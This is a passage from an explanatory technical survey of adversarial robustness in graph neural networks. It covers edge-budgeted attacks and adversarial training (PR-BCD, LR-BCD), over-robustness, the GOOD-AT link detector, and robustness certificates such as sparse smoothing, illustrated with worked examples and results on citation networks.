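| No limit | 0.33 |

A larger training budget therefore pushes β down towards one third, which makes the model misclassify some other nodes. For example, a class A node might have feature −0.5 and four neighbours, three with feature +1 and one with −1. The model classifies it correctly only if β is above 0.5, so protecting v against two added links means misclassifying this node even without an attack.

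In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Cora, training with a budget of 5% of the edges gave almost no protection once the attacker could change 10%, while training with a 20% budget raised the error on the clean graph by about three percentage points. On the large OGB arXiv graph, Gosch and colleagues found that training with a 10% budget roughly doubled the number of edges an attacker had to change to make the model less accurate than a neural network that ignores edges.

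### What a global budget permits

A small percentage of all edges can be far more than a single node has. Gosch and colleagues say that in Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows 798 changes, although most nodes have fewer than three edges. That figure seems to count each edge twice. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes with an average of 5.68 edges each, which makes about 7,980 distinct edges, and 5% of those is 399. Even 399 changes would let an attacker replace all the neighbours of many nodes.

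Attacks with only a global budget concentrate their changes on particular nodes, so the attacker chooses nearly all the neighbours of many nodes the model trains on. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, on a small social network of karate club members. The version trained with only a global budget almost ignored the links. Such a model resists changes to edges very well but gets little benefit from the graph.

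### A separate budget for each node

Gosch and colleagues therefore designed LR-BCD (locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent), which limits how many edges can change at each node as well as in the whole graph. Earlier attacks on single nodes had per-node limits, but according to the paper, no earlier attack on many nodes at once did.

LR-BCD searches a random block of possible edits in the same way as PR-BCD, the attack with only a global budget. Each candidate edit has a value, which gradient steps raise if the edit increases the model's loss. The difference is in how the attack brings these values back within the budget. PR-BCD subtracts the same amount from all of them. Finding the nearest permitted point is much harder when every node has its own limit, so LR-BCD uses a greedy shortcut:

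1. Sort the candidate edits from the highest value to the lowest.
2. Take the next edit on the list, and check the remaining global budget and the remaining local budgets of both nodes it would link or unlink.
3. If all three budgets have room, accept the edit and subtract its strength from each of them. Otherwise skip it.
4. Continue until the global budget or the list runs out.

During LR-BCD's search, an edit can have fractional strength and uses only that fraction of the budgets. At the end, LR-BCD goes through the list of edits again and counts each one it accepts as a whole change. The result always fits the budgets, so LR-BCD doesn't need the random draws that PR-BCD uses to choose its final edits.

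For example, suppose the global budget is two changes and each paper's local budget is half its number of links, rounded down. Paper P has two links, Q has four, R has six and T has one, so their local budgets are 1, 2, 3 and 0. All the candidate edits add a link.

| New link | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P to Q | 0.9 | Accepted, which uses up P's budget |
| P to R | 0.8 | Skipped, because P has no budget left |
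| Q to T | 0.7 | Skipped, because T's budget is zero |
| Q to R | 0.6 | Accepted, which uses up the global budget |

If the global budget had been the only limit, the attack could have made the top two edits, both at P, and doubled P's number of links.

The greedy shortcut doesn't seem to weaken the attack much. On Cora-ML, LR-BCD without local budgets did about as much damage as PR-BCD. Adding the local budgets reduced the damage, but a 25% budget still lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy to 48.5%, compared with 38.0% under PR-BCD. Sorting is also fast enough that LR-BCD can handle graphs as large as PR-BCD can.

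Local budgets bring back the risk of training on attacks that are too small. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so the budget allows them at most one change, or none if they have a single link. Training therefore never includes an attack that adds two links to a paper that has two.

### Training with one kind of budget and testing with the other

On Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues trained one version of GPRGNN with each attack at a budget of 20%, then tested both versions against both attacks at 25%. The test nodes were absent from the training graph, and both versions used self-training.

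| Training of GPRGNN | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Self-training only | 73.7% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| Self-training and LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Self-training and PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Each version did best against the attack it was trained on, but only by 1.6 points under LR-BCD and 3.4 points under PR-BCD. The standard errors are more than four points, so these leads could be due to chance, and so robustness largely carried over between the two attacks. This is less surprising than it would be for unrelated attacks, because the two share a gradient search and differ mainly in their budgets.

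The transfer looks weaker if the gain from self-training is subtracted. Against PR-BCD, training on PR-BCD added 6.7 points to the self-trained model, while training on LR-BCD added 3.3, about half as much. Against LR-BCD, training on PR-BCD gave three quarters as much protection as training on LR-BCD.

Gosch and colleagues used Citeseer to argue that a model is most robust to the kind of attack it trained on. Their results on three other citation networks don't fit this pattern. The table compares the same two versions of GPRGNN, again at a testing budget of 25%.

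| Network | LR-BCD attack, trained on LR-BCD | LR-BCD attack, trained on PR-BCD | PR-BCD attack, trained on LR-BCD | PR-BCD attack, trained on PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.0% | 72.1% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 74.4% | 76.7% | 60.8% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 74.7% | 76.3% | 59.9% | 68.8% |

Training with only a global budget gave better results against both attacks. The leads were about two points under LR-BCD, which could again be chance, and between 5 and 9 points under PR-BCD. One likely reason is that a global budget permits every graph that LR-BCD could produce with the same total budget, plus many others. A model that is robust to the worst graph in the larger set should also be robust to those in the smaller one.

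On Cora, this extra robustness lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.4% to 79.9%. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, the difference was less than one percentage point.

The large arXiv network gave the opposite result. Gosch and colleagues trained there with a 5% budget and a stricter local limit of a quarter of each node's links. Under a PR-BCD attack at 10%, GPRGNN was 50.3% accurate after ordinary training, 48.4% after training on LR-BCD and 44.4% after training on PR-BCD. For APPNP, which has fixed diffusion coefficients, the figures were 46.9%, 50.4% and 44.7%. Training with the local limit (LR-BCD) therefore worked better for both models than training with only a global budget (PR-BCD), even though the test attack had no local limit. Training with only a global budget left both models less accurate than ordinary training did. The lack of self-training on this network may be part of the reason.

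### What the two versions learn about neighbours

Models with similar accuracies can be very different. Gosch and colleagues examined the filter that each version of GPRGNN had learned. The filter describes how strongly the network passes on different patterns of values across the graph. Linked nodes have similar values in a low-frequency pattern and very different values in a high-frequency one.

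The invented model shows how a filter relates to β, the weight on neighbours. If all of a node's neighbours share its feature, its score equals that feature, whatever β is. If they all have the opposite feature, its score is its own feature multiplied by 1 − 2β.

| β | Neighbours have the same feature | Neighbours have the opposite feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | × 1 | × −0.1 |
| 0.3 | × 1 | × 0.4 |
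| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| −0.2 | × 1 | × 1.4 |

With β = 0.55, the model is a low-pass filter: it preserves what linked nodes have in common and almost erases their differences. With β = 0, it does not use the graph and preserves everything. A negative β makes it a high-pass filter, which amplifies the differences between a node and its neighbours.

Ordinary training gave GPRGNN a low-pass filter. This suits citation networks, where linked papers usually belong to the same class and averaging over them removes noise. Training on LR-BCD kept the filter low-pass but let through a wider range of frequencies, much as lowering β from 0.55 to 0.3 does. Training on PR-BCD made the filter high-pass, and did the same on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML.

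The coefficients support the same conclusion. When the training attack had only a global budget, GPRGNN relied mainly on each node's own information. Gosch and colleagues noted that its coefficients closely resembled those the network's designers had found on graphs whose links carry no information. The training attack had in effect made the links uninformative. Training this way may be sensible if real attackers can rewrite whole neighbourhoods, but it discards useful evidence if they can change only one or two links per node.

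### When an edit changes the correct answer

Robust accuracy is a misleading guide to the budget if some edits change the class a node ought to have. In the invented model, v survives the deletion of its link to the +1 neighbour only if β is below 1/3. Compare it with a class A node that has feature −0.5 and only +1 neighbours. Its score is

−0.5 × (1 − β) + β

which is positive only if β is above 1/3. No value of β classifies both nodes as class A.

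After the deletion, the two nodes are mirror images. Node v has a feature of 0.5 and a neighbour with −1, while the other node has a feature of −0.5 and neighbours with +1. If a node's neighbours are better evidence of its class than its own feature, the other node belongs to class A and the altered v looks like a member of class B. Adversarial training nevertheless keeps the label A for v. This trains the model to rely on the neighbours in one case and disregard them in the other, although the evidence is equally strong in both.

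In their study of over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues used a reference classifier to separate two kinds of error. The reference gives the most likely class of a node on any version of the graph. When the tested model and the reference predict the same class on the clean graph, a perturbed graph is adversarial if only the model's prediction changes, and an over-robust example if only the reference's prediction changes.

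This example uses the invented model with β = 0.55 as the reference. The table gives the predicted class of v, with the score in brackets.

| Edit | Reference, β = 0.55 | Model with β = 0.8 | Model with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (+0.225) | A (+0.10) | A (+0.35) |
| Add one link to a −1 node | A (+0.04) | B (−0.17) | A (+0.25) |
| Add two links to −1 nodes | B (−0.05) | B (−0.30) | A (+0.20) |
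| Delete the link to the +1 neighbour | B (−0.325) | B (−0.70) | A (+0.05) |

The original model, with β at 0.8, makes only one mistake, when an attacker adds a single link. Its other two changes of class are correct. The model with β at 0.3 never changes its answer and would have perfect robust accuracy on v, but it is over-robust to the last two edits. By this reference, the retrained model's score of −0.05 after two added links no longer counts as a failure.

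Nobody knows the reference for real graphs, but Gosch and colleagues could calculate it for their artificial graphs, which had 1,000 nodes split equally into two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being linked if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they weren't, which gives each node about as many same-class and different-class links as in Cora.

With these probabilities, each link to a class A node multiplies the odds of class A by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, and each link to a class B node divides them by 4.2. A typical class A node has three links to its own class and one to the other, so its links favour class A by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. Adding a link to class B or deleting one to class A lowers the odds to 4.2 to 1. After two such edits the links favour neither class, and after three they favour class B by 4.2 to 1. Class A is then the more likely answer only if the node's features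 outweigh its links.

How often changed edges alter a node's most likely class depends on how well the features separate the classes. Gosch and colleagues varied this separation and linked every test node to as many nodes of the other class as each budget allowed. The table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changed. The first column gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the features.

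| Accuracy from features alone | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes | As many changes as the node has links | Two more than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 53.8% | 73.0% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 83.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 47.0% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

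In the row for 68.4%, adding the links raises the best possible accuracy by about 23 points, to 91.7%. A GCN on Cora gains about 24 points from the links, so this row is probably the closest match to Cora, although Cora has seven classes. If that match holds, two changes per node are enough to alter the correct answer for about a quarter of nodes.

The last column is the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack, so some of the new predictions Nettack caused may have been right for the altered graph.

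A local budget of half a node's links is much safer than any of these, but it can still allow an edit that changes a node's most likely class, because it limits the number of edits and not how much evidence each one removes. Node v has two links, so LR-BCD could make one change, which is enough for the deletion that turns v into a class B node. In the artificial graphs, one change altered the most likely class of up to 14% of nodes.

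Gosch and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's measured robustness is over-robustness. They first counted all the changes a model withstood, then only those that left the most likely class intact. The attack could change as many links as each node had, and the features alone gave 59.0% accuracy. Under a deliberately weak attack, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. This attack linked each node to the members of the other class with the most similar features. Those links change the correct class as much as any others but are the least likely to change the model's prediction. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%.

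To remedy this, they combined the network's predictions with label propagation, which lowered the GCN's share from 30.3% to 20.9% under the weak attack without reducing accuracy. They also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when a new node joins the graph, if robustness covers only edits that preserve the most likely class. A classifier that always picks the most likely class is then optimal for both. The proof assumes that the network can represent such a classifier, but a GCN may be unable to.

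Robust accuracy uses the original labels even after edges change, so a model can score well by ignoring a node's neighbours, even where they have become good evidence for another class. In the cross-tests on citation networks, the higher scores after training on PR-BCD may therefore partly reflect over-robustness, but nobody can measure how much without a reference classifier for Cora or Pubmed.

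### Removing suspicious links instead

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, concluded that ordinary adversarial training can teach a model incorrect information. They rewrote its objective as

min over θ of [ max over permitted graphs of E KL( p(y | x, N) ‖ p_θ(y | x, N′) ) ]

x is a node's features, N its original neighbourhood and N′ its perturbed one. p is the true distribution of classes, p_θ is the model's, and KL measures the distance between them. Training therefore pulls the model's prediction for the perturbed neighbourhood towards the true distribution for the original one. This is harmless for images, because the permitted pixel changes don't alter the true class. But a budget for a whole graph lets the attacker transform one node's neighbourhood, and the node's true class given N′ may be different.

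The derivation shows that training can teach wrong answers, but not how often it does. Li and colleagues relied on the earlier work on over-robustness for evidence that classes really change. They acknowledged that node-level or edge-level limits, such as those in LR-BCD, can reduce the problem. The gains on new nodes in the citation networks also suggest that wrong labels limit the benefit of adversarial training but don't eliminate it.

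Their own method, GOOD-AT, uses perturbed graphs to train a detector of harmful links and leaves the classifier alone:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and freeze its weights.
2. Attack it with projected gradient descent to obtain a perturbed graph.
3. Describe each link by the features of the two nodes it joins and the GCN's values for them.
4. Train a small network, the detector, to tell the attacker's links from the original ones. The attacker's links are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the links in the clean data.
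5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several detectors. The attack samples its final edits at random, so each detector trains on a different perturbed graph.
6. Before classifying a new graph, delete every link that at least one detector flags, then run the frozen GCN on what remains.

Here, a large training budget gives the detectors more examples of harmful links. It can't make the classifier learn a wrong label, because the classifier never trains on a perturbed graph. Li and colleagues tried budgets from 10% to 100%.

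Step 6 is strict because one detector's flag is enough to delete an edge. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, independently of the others, GOOD-AT would delete 18% of genuine edges. In practice, the strict rule did little harm. Going from 5 detectors to 20 raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.3% on clean Cora, and from 73.4% to 76.8% with 15% of the edges changed.

Li and colleagues ran their main test on the perturbed graphs from Mujkanovic and colleagues' study of adaptive attacks. They scored each defence by how far its accuracy stayed above that of a network that ignores links, over budgets of up to 15%. On Cora, a GCN that lost no accuracy would score 0.61. GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 against evasion attacks designed for eight other models. It was the best defence against all of them except the attack on SVD-GCN, which did little damage to any other model.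 Most of these attacks differ from the one used to train GOOD-AT's detectors, so the detectors seem able to recognise harmful links from attacks they weren't trained on.

They also attacked GOOD-AT with full knowledge of its detectors. One adaptive attack discarded any edit that a detector would flag and sampled another. The other penalized suspicious links in the loss that guided its search. The table gives accuracy on Cora.

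| Model and attack | 3% of edges changed | 9% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard attack | 78.3% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT, standard attack | 84.3% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT, attack discards flagged edits | 82.6% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| GOOD-AT, attack penalises suspicious links | 82.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |

The adaptive attacks did more damage than the standard one, but much less than the standard attack did to an undefended GCN. Li and colleagues hypothesize, without proving it, that attackers face a trade-off because the most harmful links are also the least like ordinary ones and therefore the easiest to detect. The attack that discards flagged edits uses the detectors only in its final sampling step, so a search that avoided detection from the start might find links that are both harmful and hard to detect. The results also vary between experiments. The 81.6% under the standard attack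 is almost five points higher than the 76.8% for 20 detectors with the same share of edges changed, and they do not explain the difference.

GOOD-AT can remove links an attacker added but can't restore links the attacker deleted. If an attacker deletes v's link to its +1 neighbour, the only remaining link is genuine, so a perfect detector would keep it and the GCN would still misclassify v. This limitation matters less for attacks that mostly add links, as Metattack did on Cora.

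In the main tests, the detectors also trained on the clean links of the test nodes, so a detector could do well by memorising which links were in the original graph. Transductive tests of evasion are unreliable for a similar reason, because a defence can save a copy of the clean graph. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the test nodes removed from training and report that GOOD-AT again did better than the other defences. None of those defences was an adversarially trained GPRGNN, so the comparison doesn't show whether perturbed graphs are more useful for training a detector or for training the classifier itself.

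## Can anything be guaranteed against attacks not used in training?

A model that withstands every attack tried on it may still fail against another. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a prediction, so it covers every attack that stays within that limit. Certificates for graph neural networks exist, but they cover only small changes, and some models can be certified largely because they make little use of edges.

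### A certificate worked out by hand

The invented model from the earlier sections is simple enough to certify without a computer. Node v has feature 0.5, and β is the weight on its neighbours. If every node's feature lies between −1 and +1, no set of edge changes can push the mean of v's neighbours below −1. Its score is therefore always at least

0.5 × (1 − β) − β = 0.5 − 1.5β

which is positive if β is below 1/3. With β = 0.3, the score can't fall below +0.05, so v keeps its class however many edges an attacker adds or deletes.

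The proof depends on the limit on features. If an attacker replaces v's neighbours with fake nodes whose feature is −1.5, the score falls to 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10 and the prediction changes. The certificate is still correct because it doesn't cover fake nodes with features outside the limit.

Such a short argument doesn't work for a real network, because its layers are nonlinear and there are far too many possible graphs. Researchers instead either calculate bounds on the network's possible outputs or add random noise to the graph and reason about the network's votes across the noisy copies.

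### Sparse smoothing step by step

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, took the second approach. Their method, sparse smoothing, works with any graph neural network because it uses only the predicted classes:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing edge with probability p₊.
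2. Run the model on the copy and record the class it predicts for the target node.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the winning class's share of the votes, in case the sample was a lucky one.
5. Work out the smallest share that class could have if an attacker had changed a given number of edges before the noise. If the share is still above half, no such attack can change the result.

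The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, which is a different classifier from the original model.

Gosch and colleagues used this method to test their adversarially trained models. They set p₋ to 0.6 and p₊ to 0.01 and drew 100,000 noisy copies. They used a significance level of 5%, so a node's certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong because of the sampling.

With these settings, step 5 is easy to follow for an attacker who adds one edge.

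| Noisy copies | Made from the clean graph | Made from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the attacker's edge | 1% | 40% |
| Do not contain it | 99% | 60% |

Copies without the attacker's edge have the same distribution whether they come from the clean graph or the attacked one, so the winning class gets the same share of their votes in both cases. Suppose it has 90% of all votes on the clean graph. In the worst case, it loses on every copy that contains the edge, so all its votes come from the 99% of copies without it, and it wins 0.90/0.99 = 91% of those. On the attacked graph, only 60% of copies lack the edge, so the class wins 91% of 60%, or 55% of the votes, which is still a majority. If it had started with 80%, it could have fallen to 48%, and the prediction would not be certified. Certification requires more than 82.5% of the votes on the clean graph.

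For larger attacks, the calculation sorts the noisy copies by how many of the attacker's changes they match. An attack with r changes gives r + 1 groups, however large the graph is. The table shows the share of votes a class needs before the attack, using the two-class version of the calculation.

| Edges changed | Share needed if the attacker adds them | Share needed if the attacker deletes them |
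|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 99.95% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 95.9% |

Additions are much harder to certify because a particular missing edge appears in only 1% of the clean graph's noisy copies, so the votes contain little information about how the model behaves when that edge is present. This matters because most attackers prefer adding edges to deleting them.

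The number of sampled copies also limits the guarantee. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same class, the lower confidence limit is about 99.997%, which is enough to guarantee the prediction against six added edges but not seven. Drawing a million copies, as Bojchevski and colleagues did, would raise the maximum to only eight edges.

More noise would allow larger budgets but make the graph harder to classify. Using separate flip probabilities for existing and missing entries eases this trade-off. When Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN against changes to node features, a single flip probability of 0.1 gave an average certificate of 2.0 changes. With probabilities of 0.6 for existing entries and 0.01 for missing ones, the averages were 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions.

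### Certified accuracy on three citation networks

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the voting procedure classifies correctly and can certify. The table gives Gosch and colleagues' results for three added edges. Soft Median is a defence without adversarial training that gives less weight to neighbours with unusual values. The LR-BCD attack has both global and local budgets, while PR-BCD has only a global one.

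| Model | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 1.7% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| GCN trained with LR-BCD | 12.4% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary APPNP | 32.9% | 41.2% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary GPRGNN | 44.1% | 37.7% | 47.4% |
| Soft Median | 62.0% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD | 69.1% | 67.5% | 74.1% |
| GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD | 70.7% | 74.8% | 79.0% |

The network design matters at least as much as the training. On Citeseer, replacing the GCN with GPRGNN added 42 percentage points, and adversarial training with LR-BCD added another 25. Without adversarial training, Soft Median gained 60 points over the GCN. Training the GCN with LR-BCD added 11 points on Citeseer but made no clear difference on Cora or Cora-ML.

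Even the 25 points may overstate what adversarial training contributed, because the adversarially trained models also used self-training and the results include no model that used self-training alone.

The design probably matters so much because of the amount of noise. Bojchevski and colleagues had warned that flipping entries of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 0.01 would give each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with an average of six real ones, and make the smoothed classifier useless. With p₋ at 0.6, a node also loses more than half of its real neighbours, so over 90% of its neighbours in a noisy copy are random. Bojchevski and colleagues had used 0.6 and 0.01 to certify changes to features. To certify edges and features together, they set the edge probabilities to 0.4 for deletion and 0.00002 for addition, which adds a random neighbour to only about one node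 in 18.

A GCN has to average over all these random neighbours. On Citeseer, smoothing lowered its accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3% before any attack. GPRGNN can rely more on a node's own features, and the accuracy of the version trained with LR-BCD fell only from 73.7% to 72.3%.

Certified accuracy at these settings therefore partly measures how little a model depends on a node's neighbours. A network that ignored edges would give the same answer on every noisy copy, so every node it classified correctly would be certified. The GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD relies mainly on each node's own information, and it is the best model in all three columns. On Cora-ML, its accuracy under noise was 80.0% without an attack, only one percentage point above its certified accuracy for three added edges.

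Some of these certificates may also guarantee that a prediction stays the same when it should change. In the artificial graphs that best match Cora, adding three links changed the most likely class of about 47% of nodes, so a classifier that always followed the most likely class could be certified for at most about 53%. The GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD is certified for 74.8% of Cora's nodes, which suggests over-robustness if the artificial graphs represent Cora well.

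These figures aren't comparable with robust accuracy under a 25% budget, because the certificate covers three changes in the whole graph, while LR-BCD with a 25% budget could make about 200 on Cora-ML. A model with high certified accuracy has no guarantee against an attack of that size.

### Training on the certificate itself

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed graph that the attack happened to find. Some certificates instead give an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change can cause:

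loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound from a certificate

The developer can train directly on the upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided that the bound changes smoothly with the model's weights. Lowering this bound far enough must also lower the worst-case loss, whereas lowering the loss found by an attack may not.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, did this for changes to node features. Their method covers GCNs with features that are either 0 or 1, such as the presence of a word, and it assumes that the edges stay fixed. The attacker may flip up to q features at each node and Q in total, including features of the target's neighbours. For a target t with class y*, they define the worst-case margin against another class y as

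m(y*, y) = min over permitted X̃ of [ f(X̃)_{y*} − f(X̃)_y ]

where X̃ is the altered feature matrix and f gives t's class scores. If this margin is positive for every other class, t has a certificate.

Finding the minimum exactly is too hard, so Zügner and Günnemann calculate a lower bound. They let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and loosen the nonlinear function between the layers, which sets negative values to zero. For example, if the attacker can move an input to this function anywhere between −1 and 3, the loosened version allows an input of 0 to give any output from 0 to 0.75, instead of exactly 0. Finding the minimum then becomes a linear problem that can be solved efficiently. The loosened problem includes every case in the original, so its minimum can't be higher than the true margin. A positive bound therefore proves robustness, but a negative bound may mean only that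 the calculation was too loose.

Zügner and Günnemann could certify few nodes in ordinary GCNs. Training on the bound increased robustness by up to four times, with little effect on accuracy. They included unlabelled nodes in this training, because making a node's prediction stable doesn't require knowing its true class.

The choice of loss matters for those nodes. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024), which presents another certificate for feature changes that developers can train on, describes two options. One is a form of cross-entropy, which always rewards a larger margin. The other is a hinge loss,

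max(t − m, 0)

where m is the bound on the margin and t is a chosen threshold. The hinge loss stops pushing once the margin reaches t. This suits unlabelled nodes, whose assumed classes are the model's own predictions and may be wrong. In the invented model, v's bound is 0.5 − 1.5β. With t = 0.05, the hinge loss is 0.75 when β is 0.8 and reaches zero when β falls to 0.3, so training has no reason to reduce the neighbours' weight any further on v's account.

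### Certificates for changed edges

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) presents a certificate against edge changes for models whose scores are a linear function of personalised PageRank. In personalised PageRank, a walker starts at node t and at each step either follows a random edge, with probability α, or jumps back to t. The share of time the walker spends at a node is that node's weight in t's prediction. The model calculates class scores from each node's features alone, then adds them up using these weights. Models of this kind include label propagation and a close variant of PPNP (the model on which APPNP is based), but not the standard GCN.

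An attacker wants to change the edges so that the walker spends more time at nodes favouring the wrong class. If each node has its own budget and there is no global limit, this procedure finds the best attack:

1. Start with any permitted set of edge changes.
2. For every node, calculate how much the walker will gain for the wrong class from there onwards.
3. At each node, choose the changes that would raise this gain most, up to the node's budget.
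4. Repeat from step 2 until the choices stop changing.

The result is exact, so if the worst attack leaves t's class unchanged, t has a certificate, and otherwise the procedure has found an attack that works. For a given pair of classes, the same changes are optimal for every target, so one run per pair covers the whole graph. Cora has seven classes, so it needs at most 49 runs.

Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead calculate a lower bound on the margin, which can fail to certify nodes that are robust. They report that training models on their certificates increased the number of certified nodes, with the same or better accuracy on clean graphs.

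Bojchevski and colleagues later compared sparse smoothing with two earlier certificates. They tested the PageRank certificate on only 50 nodes because the calculation with a global budget was slow, taking more than 12 hours for added edges. For deleted edges, smoothing certified considerably more nodes than the PageRank certificate. For features, smoothing did slightly better than Zügner and Günnemann's certificate on deletions and worse on additions. Neither comparison is fully direct, because smoothing certifies a voting procedure, while the older methods certify the original model.

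Bojchevski and colleagues trained their models on noisy copies, which consistently improved the certificates for features. They expected adversarial training to help too, as it does for images, but left it for future work because they lacked a suitable attack on the smoothed classifier. Gosch and colleagues' results partly support that expectation, although they attacked the ordinary model during training and applied the smoothing afterwards.

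### Bounds on average robustness

Another line of theory concerns how much a model's output changes on average. Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), links a network's expected robustness to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal. Multiplying a vector by an orthonormal matrix preserves the vector's length. Abbahaddou's GCORN is a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal during training to make it more resistant to attacks on node features.

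A two-layer GCN shows why orthonormal weight matrices should help. Neither multiplying by the scaled adjacency matrix Â nor setting negative values to zero can increase the overall size of a change to the features. If both weight matrices are orthonormal, the total change in the class scores is therefore no larger than the total change in the features. If each weight matrix could triple the length of its input, the change might grow ninefold.

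Average robustness is a better guide to accidental errors in the data than to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can pick the worst edit. In the invented model with β = 0.55, v keeps its class after gaining a link to any existing node, but not after losing its link to the +1 neighbour. In a graph the size of Cora, that is one harmful edit among 2,707 possible changes to v's links. The model is 99.96% robust on average, but an attacker can still change v's class by removing that one link.

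### Poisoned training data

All these edge and feature certificates assume that the attacker acts after training. Bojchevski and colleagues note that sparse smoothing can still help if someone has already added edges to the graph the model classifies. A few deletions would then recover the clean graph, so a certificate covering that many deletions guarantees that both graphs get the same prediction. Noise that only deletes edges made these certificates much stronger. However, the guarantee holds for fixed weights, so it does not apply if the developer also trained on the altered graph, because training on the clean graph would have produced a different model.

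In principle, smoothing can cover training as well as classification, because it works with any function of the graph, including one that trains a model and then classifies the target. Each noisy copy of the graph would need its own trained model. With 100,000 copies and 200 gradient computations per model, ordinary training would take 20 million gradient computations. Xu and colleagues' adversarial training, at about 21,000 per model, would take 2.1 billion. The certificate would still cover only as many changed edges as its budget allows, and covering altered labels or features would require adding noise to those too.
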